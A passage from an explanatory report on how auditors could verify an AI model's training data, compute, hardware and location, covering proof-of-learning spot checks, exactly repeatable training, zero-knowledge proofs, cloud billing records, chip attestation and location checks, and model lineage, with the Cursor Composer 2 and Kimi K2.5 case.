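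The differences come mainly from rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds almost every result to fit. Suppose it keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 up to 101.

Training involves sums with thousands of terms, and a graphics chip splits each sum among many small processors working in parallel. The order of the additions depends on the chip's design and on how many chips share the work. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, add that the order can also change because processors wait varying lengths of time for data from memory.

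*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes. When a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, it may round once or twice. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Different makes of chip draw different random numbers from the same *seed*, the number that starts a random sequence. Many programs also change the order of the documents when the number of chips changes.

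Each error is tiny, but the errors build up because every training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split an 8-billion-parameter model across four chips instead of two and changed nothing else. Some of its next-word predictions changed before training had begun. With 4-bit numbers, which make training cheaper, 18 times as many predictions changed as with 16-bit numbers.

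Engineers can make training runs more repeatable. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's training software, describes fixing the random seed as a low-overhead way to make runs on the same set-up follow the same course, and treats bit-for-bit identical results as a separate goal. According to Rhyner and colleagues, Nvidia's Megatron Core software achieves identical results with a slowdown of about 2%, but only if the chips and the division of work stay the same. An auditor could rent matching machines. Borrowing Larch's would be easier, but would mean trusting computers that Larch controls.

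### Rerunning a sample

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to check a training run without repeating all of it. One aim was to help a developer whose model had been stolen show that it had trained the model. The developer saves checkpoints throughout the run and records which data it used between them. An auditor picks some of the segments between checkpoints, reruns each one from its first checkpoint and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. Because of rounding, the auditor has to accept a close match.

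Suppose a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the auditor checks *k* of them at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a genuine segment, and the auditor finds nothing only if all *k* do. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If a run has 10,000 segments and the auditor reruns 300, the auditor repeats 3% of the work. If 1% of the segments are false, the auditor has a 95% chance of catching the developer. If only one segment is false, the chance is 3%, and the auditor would have to rerun 9,500 segments to raise it to 95%.

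Spot checks therefore work well against a developer that has invented much of its record, but badly against one that has hidden something small. Even a single segment can hold a lot of text. Donaghy and colleagues trained the language model OPEN-1B in 2026, using about 4.7 million tokens in each step for most of the run, enough for roughly 36 novels of 100,000 words. If only one of the run's 80,957 steps had contained pirated novels, an auditor who replayed 300 steps at random would have had a 0.4% chance of checking that step.

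A certifier might accept that risk for 36 novels in a very large collection, because the publishers would lose little. It could hardly accept it for patient records or images of child abuse, where even a few files matter. Security is also a problem because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, a few documents can be enough to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

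If Larch had trained on 100 billion tokens of pirated books between two checkpoints and left those steps out of the record, only the segment between those checkpoints would be false. But the weights would probably have moved unusually far in that segment. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would manage training data, mentions the rule of thumb that auditors check the segments with the largest changes, but warns that no method of choosing segments had a formal guarantee of security. A sensible auditor would check both those segments and a random sample.

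Larch could also have trained on the books before the record began and presented the resulting weights as its random starting weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method for committing to the random seed in advance. If the seed also generates the starting weights, the auditor can recreate them and compare them with the ones Larch presented.

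Choi and colleagues introduced the term *proof-of-training-data* for any procedure by which a developer can convince an auditor which data produced a model. Another of their checks uses the tendency of models to do unusually well, for a while, on examples they have just seen. A checkpoint should therefore be better at predicting the documents listed immediately before it than similar documents it has not seen. If it isn't, the developer probably trained on something else. The auditor only has to run the model for this check, which takes much less computation than retraining it.

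Their checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time. But Srivastava and colleagues object that models may not always show this temporary improvement. They also object that the method covers only supervised learning, in which the model learns from examples with known answers. It therefore leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and learns from their scores. Developers often use reinforcement learning to turn a base model into an assistant.

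Researchers had by then shown that a dishonest developer could forge early proofs of learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists making such proofs robust, and making them practical for very large runs, as unsolved problems. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to forgery partly to the rounding errors, which force an auditor to accept approximate matches and may therefore let a close forgery pass.

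Newer work makes training exactly repeatable, so checks no longer have to rely on a close match, and it also reduces the storage required. To restart a run, an auditor needs a checkpoint containing the weights and the running averages that the training program uses to adjust them. At OPEN-1B's settings, these take 10 bytes per parameter. A checkpoint would therefore take about 10 terabytes for a model of about a trillion parameters, such as the one in Simpson's *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (2026). *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking scientists' training runs, commits to all the checkpoints from one pass over the data with a single hash, then deletes all but the segments drawn for checking. The hash stops the scientist from changing those segments after learning which ones were drawn.

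### Training that repeats exactly

Srivastava and colleagues found a way for two different chips to arrive at identical weights. The developer calculates with more digits than it needs and rounds the result of each layer of the model. The chips usually disagree only in the digits that rounding removes. Occasionally, though, a result falls so close to a rounding boundary that one chip gets 2.4999, which rounds to 2, and the other gets 2.5001, which rounds to 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way when the two might disagree.

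They tried this on three types of Nvidia chip with a 23-million-parameter image classifier and GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter language model. The weights matched exactly for every pair of chips. Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor typically needed no more than about 25 corrections per step, but the developer couldn't predict which ones, so it had to log millions of decisions. For GPT-2, the compressed log grew by about 20 megabytes per step.

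A dishonest developer could use the log to steer the auditor towards one of several slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues think the developer could not plant a chosen backdoor this way, because all those models come from the agreed data and differ very little.

Exact matching also makes disputes easy to settle. Suppose Larch and the auditor both run the whole training, hash the weights after every step, and end up with different final hashes. They compare their hashes from halfway through. If these match, the disagreement began in the second half, and if not, in the first. They keep halving the part where it began, and for a run as long as OPEN-1B's, 17 comparisons are enough to find the first step at which they differ. A judge with one modest computer can then rerun that step and see whether Larch or the auditor is wrong.

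*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this procedure to large language models. It avoids the rounding log by using RepOps, a library that makes different chips do the arithmetic in the same way. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with RepOps took about 60% longer on an Nvidia A100. Resolving a dispute takes little computing, but the total computing at least doubles, because a second party has to repeat the whole training run to discover whether there is anything to dispute.

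### OPEN-1B

Gensyn, which developed RepOps, has used it for a complete training run. The run produced OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens, and took about four weeks on 48 Nvidia H100 chips. Gensyn published the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and hashes for individual steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary graphics card or a Mac and should get exactly the published result.

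RepOps does this by fixing every detail that is usually left to the chip. It adds numbers in a set order, rounds after multiplying and again after adding, and treats extremely small numbers as zero on all machines. It calculates each random number from the seed and a position in a list, so the number is the same whichever chip uses it. The documents also stay in the same order however many chips there are. Gensyn had to restart the run several times because of engineering problems, and it used the repeated steps to check that the hashes agreed.

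One computer would take years to replay the whole run, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps. Volunteers who chose steps at random could leave gaps, and would need about 960,000 checks, on average, to cover all 80,957 steps. A certifier would do better to assign the steps. It might also want its own version of RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. A fault in RepOps could affect the original run and the replays in the same way, so the hashes would still match.

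The main drawback is speed. OPEN-1B's software was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than a well-optimised ordinary version, depending on the number of chips. Hashing added about six seconds to each step, or 21% of the total time with all 48 chips. Partly because training was slower, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much text as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model, and OPEN-1B scores lower on average.

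### Cheaper repeatability

Rhyner and colleagues get rid of most of this slowdown. If a chip adds numbers without rounding along the way, it gets the same sum in any order. Exact addition is normally slow, but they apply it to 4-bit numbers, which are so coarse that the chip's usual method often gives the exact sum. Their program, CertiSum, uses a quick test to find the sums for which this is certain and calculates the others more carefully. In their training data, the chip already had enough digits for 99.2% of the results of large multiplications.

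They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD and Nvidia chips and got identical weights. A full run would have hundreds of times as many steps, but the short test is less of a weakness than it would be for an approximate method, because there are no small errors to build up. On models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, CertiSum made each step 12% to 60% slower with larger inputs and up to 77% slower with smaller ones.

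Developers have their own reasons to want exact repeatability. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues at the University of Michigan and ByteDance, compares large training runs bit by bit to find software bugs and faulty chips. The measurements engineers usually compare, such as the average error, are too noisy to show where a problem started. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a tool that keeps each batch of data the same when the number of chips changes. If large developers adopt such tools to fix their own bugs, a certifier could require them without making certification much more expensive.

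But OPEN-1B covers only the initial training. In reinforcement learning, as Rhyner and colleagues explain, one program generates the answers and another calculates how likely the model was to give them. The two programs often do the arithmetic differently and get different results, so an auditor would have to reproduce both programs' calculations.

### Proving a run without showing it

To rerun any part of the training, an auditor has to see the data and the weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* notes that developers may hesitate to reveal them for commercial reasons. Developers could keep both secret by using a *zero-knowledge proof*, a file that lets a checker confirm that someone did a calculation correctly without seeing the numbers that went into it.

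The details vary, but many such proofs work roughly as follows:

1. The developer writes down every number that comes up in the calculation and commits to the whole list, much as it would with a hash.
2. It turns each addition and multiplication into an equation that the numbers have to satisfy.
3. It combines the equations into one polynomial, an expression such as 3*x*² + 5*x* − 2 but far longer, which equals zero for every *x* if all the equations hold.
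4. The checker picks a random value of *x*, and the developer shows that the polynomial equals zero there. Extra random numbers hide the original ones.

A polynomial of degree *d* (the highest power of *x* in it) equals zero at no more than *d* values of *x*, unless it is zero everywhere. If the checker picks *x* at random from *p* possible values, a false calculation passes with probability at most *d*/*p*. A common choice for *p* is 2^255. With a degree of one billion, the probability is then less than 1 in 10^67.

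A proof can catch a false step that a spot check misses. If one step in 10,000 is false, an auditor who reruns only a few steps will probably miss it. In a proof, the same false step makes the polynomial nonzero almost everywhere, so checking the polynomial at one random point will almost certainly reveal the error.

Producing the proof takes far more work than the calculation itself. Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) proved the training of an image classifier with 10 million parameters, 16 images at a time. Srivastava and colleagues give its proving time as 22 minutes per step and its proof size as 1.36 megabytes. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the time at about 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per step, proving as many steps as OPEN-1B's training took would take 2.3 years for a model the size of that classifier, and OPEN-1B is 160 times larger.

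In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) keep the base model fixed and train only an adapter, so there are far fewer changes to prove. They report that proving each step takes 17 to 31 seconds, depending on the size of the adapter, and that a laptop can check the final proof, which is 4 to 6 megabytes, in less than a fifth of a second. At 17 seconds each, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about two days.

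These figures need some caution. Akgül and colleagues don't name their base model or give its size, so it is hard to estimate these figures for a larger one. Their dataset and batch size imply about 3,000 steps per pass over the data, but they report proofs for passes of 10,000 steps. Their proof also starts from a hash of the finished base model, so it can't show how that model was trained.

Liang and colleagues consider it impractical, with current techniques, to prove every step of a large language model's training. They prove how the finished model performs instead. The developer first commits to the model's weights. The auditor then chooses test passages, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. For the main parts of this calculation, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. The proof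 doesn't cover the training, so the proving time doesn't depend on how long the training took.

Such a proof could still help a publisher that has hidden a canary in its archive. The developer could prove what probabilities the model assigns to the hidden sentence and its 999 alternatives without giving the publisher access to the weights.

### What a certifier could afford

All these experiments are small next to the largest training runs. OPEN-1B took about 4 × 10^21 operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The largest runs of 2025 probably took more than 10^26, at least 25,000 times as many. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, 55,000 times as many as the model in the Kaizen experiment, and the default in *Stage 0*, NVIDIA's instructions for training it, is 768 chips.

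For runs of this size, only spot checks seem practical. Repeating 3% of a run of 10^26 operations would take about nine days on 10,000 chips as fast as Larch's. The auditor could repeat less of the run by dividing it into more, shorter segments, since the formula depends on the number of segments checked, not their length. If the developer also made its run exactly repeatable, the auditor would not have to argue over close matches. If CertiSum's results carry over to larger models, exact repeatability would add between an eighth and three-quarters to the training time.

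| Method | What it shows | Cost | What the auditor must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot checks with a tolerance | The segments checked roughly match the record | Storing checkpoints, and retraining the sample | Data and weights for the chosen segments |
| Spot checks on a repeatable run | The segments checked match the record exactly | The same, plus training that is 12% to 77% slower with CertiSum, or 5 to 7 times slower with OPEN-1B's software | Data and weights for the chosen segments |
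| Full repeat with dispute resolution | Every step matches the record exactly | Repeatable training, done at least twice | All the data, code and settings, and the starting weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | Every update followed the declared procedure and used only the committed data | 17 to 31 seconds per step for a small adapter | Hashes, the declared rules and the proof |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test result | The committed model gets the stated score | About 40 to 130 seconds per test, for models of 1 to 13 billion parameters | The model's design, the test passages and the proof |

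None of these methods can show that the developer obtained its data lawfully. They all start from a set of files and check what the training program did with them, and a pirated novel affects the weights in the same way as a licensed copy.

OPEN-1B is probably the most checkable language model anyone has trained, but checking its training run doesn't show whether its data was used with permission. Anyone can confirm that the model learned from a single collection of web pages, which supplied two-thirds of its data. Donaghy and colleagues call their sources permissively licensed, but a licence on a collection doesn't show that the people who wrote the pages agreed to it. Unless somebody had obtained their permission, the model would fail Fairly Trained's requirements.

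Akgül and colleagues also attach a licence tag to each document. Their proof can then show that the run used only documents with approved tags, or that no more than a set share came from a particular category. A certifier could use this to enforce a controlled-blending rule without seeing the data. But the developer writes the tags, so if Larch marked a pirated novel as licensed, the proof would still be valid.

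The certifier therefore has to check the licences separately. To confirm that both checks cover the same files, it can compare the root hash of the documents whose licences it examined with the root hash in the run it replayed. It also needs separate evidence about the computers. If a run gives the same weights on any chip, the certifier can't tell from the weights which chips the developer used.

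## Showing which computers did the training

An auditor who reruns part of Larch-7B's training still has only Larch's word that the original run took place on 256 chips in Finland.

A buyer might care which computers trained a model. A government agency may refuse a model trained on smuggled chips. A company that reports its emissions needs to know which electricity grid supplied the run. A hospital whose patients' records were used in fine-tuning may want to know that those records never left the EU. Training also uses so much computing that landlords, chip makers and power companies have evidence of it, which a certifier can use to check the rest of the developer's account.

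Export law helps less with this than one might expect. The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to some countries, but Avellar and Grunewald explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that, as of July 2026, it did not directly regulate access to those chips through the cloud. A developer that can't buy the chips may therefore still be able to rent them. Americans who help to train a model may need a licence if they know it will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organisation based in a country under a US arms embargo. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department wider powers.

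### What the cloud provider can see

A cloud provider has to know whom to bill and for what. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, interviewed providers and read their privacy policies to find out what else they know:

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Could the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly |
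| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably by slowing the run |
| How busy each chip is | Some providers do | Partly, probably by slowing the run |
| Code, data and settings | No | Not applicable |

Heim and colleagues propose that providers use these records to check what developers tell governments. A certifier could use them the same way, without opening Larch's files. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) notes that a scheme for checking customers' identities could also avoid opening their files, by relying on what they specify in their orders. It also warns that providers can ask what a customer plans to do with the chips but have trouble verifying the answer.

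Cloud providers already record how much computing each customer receives, but Avellar and Grunewald describe audits of this usage as novel. Such audits are also of little use when a developer owns its data centre, since the developer is then its own provider. The certifier could instead ask for electricity bills and chip invoices, but these would show the data centre's capacity, not what it actually ran.

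### Four million chip-hours

Suppose Larch now trains a larger model, Larch-70B, with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, the run needs

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, this takes about 4.4 million chip-hours, or roughly 6,000 chips for 30 days.

The provider can do the sum from the other end. Avellar and Grunewald multiply a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed it achieves, the seconds of use and the number of chips. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so Larch's figure assumes that its chips reach 40% of it. The certifier then compares the two sums:

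| Chip-hours in the provider's records | Speed each chip would have needed | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.75 × 10^15 operations a second | Some of the training happened elsewhere, or Larch started from an existing model or used fewer tokens |
| 4.4 million | 4 × 10^14 | The records agree with Larch's account |
| 6.6 million | 2.7 × 10^14 | Slow software, failed runs, experiments or undeclared training |

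A shortfall in chip-hours is strong evidence, because the H100s would have needed 1.75 million hours even at peak speed. The certifier can also use chip-hours to check Larch's claim that it started from random weights. If Larch had copied another company's base model and trained it on 500 billion more tokens, it would have used about 150,000 chip-hours, a thirtieth of the expected number. To hide the difference, Larch would have to rent millions of chip-hours and waste them.

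An excess of computing hours is much harder to interpret, because large runs crash and restart, and engineers test settings before a long run. A certifier could ask for the logs of failed runs, but a developer that had secretly trained on more data would have an incentive to report the extra hours as a failed run.

Small additions don't show up at all, as with Larch-7B. If the books in Books3 averaged 100,000 words, training on them once would add less than 0.2% to the run. Generating synthetic data is almost as easy to miss. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model could generate a trillion tokens with about 2% of the computing used in the main run, if the chips were as efficient at generating text as at training.

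The provider also can't see work done elsewhere. Larch might have trained an earlier model at another company's data centre and used it to write part of the 15 trillion tokens, and the records for the declared run would still match. If Larch splits the declared run between several sites, the certifier can add up their records, but only for the sites Larch names. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers should share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

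### What a chip can sign for

The provider's records don't show which program ran on the chips. For that, a certifier can turn to a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how it works on current AI chips. The hardware encrypts the protected memory and detects tampering. It also produces an attestation, in roughly these steps:

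1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the protected environment starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads.
3. The chip signs that hash.
4. The certifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program it has approved.

Chips that attest to which software they ran could stop a developer's engineers from recording one dataset and training on another. Suppose the certifier approves a single program that hashes each document while training on it. If the chips attest that this program ran unchanged, the developer can't easily substitute other data, and the certifier can know that without seeing the data. The program has to record the hashes because the attestation covers only the software.

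A large training run also needs protection across thousands of chips and the cables between them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that Nvidia's H100 encrypts its traffic with the main processor but not its own fast memory or its direct links to other H100s. The next generation encrypts both. Asad and Grunseid, of the security company Confidential.ai, tested eight of these newer chips in one machine. Protection made training cost 10% to 13% more, entirely because of encrypting the traffic between chips. They didn't test the protection against attacks or measure traffic between machines, where they expect encryption to be harder.

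Nvidia says its latest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection across a whole rack of 72 AI chips, and the system is in full production. Six thousand chips would require 84 such racks. A certifier would need attestations from all of them and some assurance about the network connecting them.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a compromise that developers with older chips could use. A small protected program on an ordinary processor holds the model and sends the heavy calculations to unprotected AI chips. It then repeats a random sample of those calculations to check the results.

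All this requires trusting the chip maker, which vouches for the keys, and whoever can physically reach the machines. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designers have tended to sacrifice resistance to physical attack for speed, so the cloud operator has to guard the hardware. That is reasonable if Larch rents its chips from a company that has no stake in Larch. If Larch owns the data centre, the company being checked is also the one guarding the hardware.

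Trusted execution environments are on sale and in use, but mainly to keep a customer's data secret from the cloud operator. The more thoroughly the hardware hides a job from the provider, the less the provider can tell a certifier about it, and the more the certifier must rely on the chip's signature.

### How far away a chip can be

A chip's signature doesn't show where the chip is. Satellite navigation is little help. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the signals often can't get through data centre walls and that people can fake them. Most proposals measure response times instead. A *landmark server* at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange.

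Light in a glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a landmark in Helsinki gets a reply from one of Larch's chips after two milliseconds. The signal can have travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres of Helsinki. As Grunewald told Transformer for *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". They could rule out Stockholm but not Tallinn, in Estonia, which is only 80 kilometres from Helsinki. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to narrow the area by combining the delays from several landmarks.

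Real signals take detours and wait in queues, so a long delay doesn't prove that a chip is far away. Operators may therefore want to estimate distance from typical internet speeds, which gives a more precise estimate but makes cheating easier. Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone with a fast private line could make a chip appear to be somewhere else, and that an intruder who took over a landmark server could falsify the timings. The method also works only once a chip is installed and connected. It would be cheap, costing under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

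*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It judges the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and argues that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends that a trusted third party run the servers and that inspectors follow up suspicious results.

Inspectors can be fooled too. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the scheme used dummy servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines that were already gone. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works, and note that having a switched-on chip sign a challenge is stronger evidence than a sticker.

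Location checks are starting to appear in products as well as papers. Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. A year later, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the US to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

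Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. Within a year of becoming law, it would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for verifying that nobody has diverted them. The Commerce Department could choose response-time checks or settle for periodic audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

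The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). On 3 December 2026, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed news that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee supported adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence act. None of the bills was law at that point.

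These measures are meant to catch smugglers, so they cover exported chips, which would include those in a data centre in Finland but not one in Texas. They also show only where a chip is at the moment of the check, not what it was working on. To link a chip's location to a training run, a certifier would want the same chip to sign both the location reply and the run's attestation, using a key that can't leave the chip.

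### Chips that keep a log

Much of this work builds on Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which asked how governments could check that nobody was secretly training a forbidden model. (Chinchilla was a large language model of the time.) The proposal has three parts:

- *On the chip*: at random moments, built-in software pauses the chip, hashes the part of the model's weights in its memory and stores the hash. The moments have to be random, or the developer could swap in false weights just beforehand.
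- *In the data centre*: the developer keeps the data, settings and checkpoints of every run. For each hash, it has to show which run produced those weights, and an auditor tests the answer by rerunning segments.
- *In the supply chain*: a register lists who owns every chip. Inspectors visit a random sample to read the logs and look for tampering.

The link between chip and model would help a mark most. If Larch had trained an undeclared model on a registered chip, the log could contain a hash that matches no declared run, which is evidence that comparing chip-hours can't provide.

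Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. Shavit calculates how many they must check to have a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days, if each chip logs its weights once every ten days on average. For an owner with 100,000 chips, catching a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations would take about 60 inspections a year, because many of the chips would have taken part. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, at 3.1 × 10^23 operations, would take about 24,000. Larch-70B would take roughly 1,200, but most fine-tuning is far too small to catch this way.

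Shavit also points out that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and that a chip can't easily detect whether it is training a model or simulating the climate. Weight logging is still a proposal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated its feasibility as medium and put it one to five years away.

Some of the newest work avoids relying on the chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia chip. A program learned what the current looked like during permitted work, which here meant answering requests or sitting idle, and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among the requests, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

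This could expose a data centre operator who claims only to serve customers but also trains a model. But the test used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and the sensor can't show what data a model is learning from. Kimpson also found that an operator who trains a model while the program is learning what normal work looks like can stop it from detecting training, without setting off any alarm. So a verifier has to control that stage.

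*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines whether a whole building's power draw can reveal training. Training repeats the same step, so in the study's model the power draw has a regular pulse, around once a second, that answering requests does not produce. Equipment that smooths out the power draw would hide this pulse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes more generally that methods for recognising training become less accurate when a developer spreads the run across several providers.

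*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would hash everything passing between a data centre and the outside world, so that data could not enter unrecorded over the network. An auditor could later pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 such checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record. Nobody has built the device yet, and the data centre would also need guards to stop anyone carrying in a disk.

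### "Trained in Finland"

A certifier that started work in December 2026 could base a statement of origin on the provider's billing records. For a run that fits on a few machines, it could add attestations. It could also ask for the results of location checks where a provider already uses them. It would not have logs of weights or hashed network traffic.

Even with perfect evidence, it isn't obvious what the statement should be. Customs authorities have long had this problem with goods made in several countries. They commonly assign a product to the country where it last changed substantially. A shirt sewn in Bangladesh from Indian cotton is therefore normally labelled "Made in Bangladesh", and the buyer learns nothing about the cotton.

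The same rule would produce odd results for a model. Larch-70B might train for 30 days in Finland and then be fine-tuned for two days in Ireland. If fine-tuning counts as a substantial change, the label would name Ireland, although nearly all the computing took place in Finland. If it doesn't, the label would leave out the stage that used the hospital's patient records. One run can also use data centres in two countries at once. And a data centre in Finland may belong to an American company, so its location alone doesn't show which governments can make demands of its owner.

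A mark would be more useful if it listed each stage of training with its site, operator and chip-hours, and showed which entries someone other than the developer had confirmed. The list would be short for a company that trains and sells its own model. It would be longer if another company downloaded the weights and trained them further on its own computers, and the original developer's cloud provider would have no record of that work.

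## Following the mark through fine-tuning, merging and distillation

A company may train another developer's model further and sell the result under its own name. The standard-setter then has to decide whether a mark on the base model passes to the new one, and whether a model built on an unmarked base can earn one. To apply these rules, the certifier needs to know the model's *lineage*, meaning the models and datasets it descends from, and sellers don't always volunteer this information.

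### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor is a popular program in which AI models write and edit computer code. In March 2026 the company behind it launched its own model, Composer 2. The launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), credited the improvement over earlier versions to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means feeding more text to a model that has already been through its main training run, so an attentive reader could infer that Composer 2 was built on an older model, which Cursor did not name.

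According to VentureBeat, a developer who posts as Fynn found the name within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displays each request on its way to the server, and one request contained the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which publishes the weights for anyone to download. The letters "rl" presumably stand for reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. Fynn would not have found the name this way if Cursor had changed the identifier.

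Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, quickly confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi. He said that about a quarter of the compute used for the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" in the launch post, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

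On 20 March Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" and that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Some Moonshot employees had apparently complained earlier that Cursor had never asked them for a licence. The blogger deepakness recorded their posts, which then disappeared, in *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*.

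Kimi's licence is the permissive MIT licence with one extra clause, which Willison quotes. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must "prominently display" the Kimi name in its interface. *Cursor Ships Composer 2* (2026) reports that Cursor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year in February 2026, or about $167 million a month, over eight times the limit. A user on Cursor's forum asked why the company had not followed the clause (*Share your experience with Composer 2!*). Cursor may not have needed to, because a separate contract can replace the terms of a public licence. Moonshot did not say in its statement whether the partnership waived the requirement.

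Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published about a week after the launch, identifies the base model as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for any one token. Cursor chose it after comparing candidates on their knowledge of code, how well they tracked a program's state, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and how efficiently they would run. It first trained the model further on a large dataset of mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks to adjust all the weights. A deployer can now look up the base model, but only Moonshot can say what data went into it.

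### Comparing two sets of weights

Fynn relied on a label that somebody had forgotten to hide. A certifier with access to the weights could test for descent directly, because training never completely erases a model's starting point. Separately trained models start from different random numbers, whereas a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them.

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), presented in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, describes one such test. It uses two parts of a language model. One is the *embedding table*, which holds a row of several thousand numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The other is a pair of matrices (grids of numbers) in each layer, called Q and K, which help determine which earlier words matter at each point.

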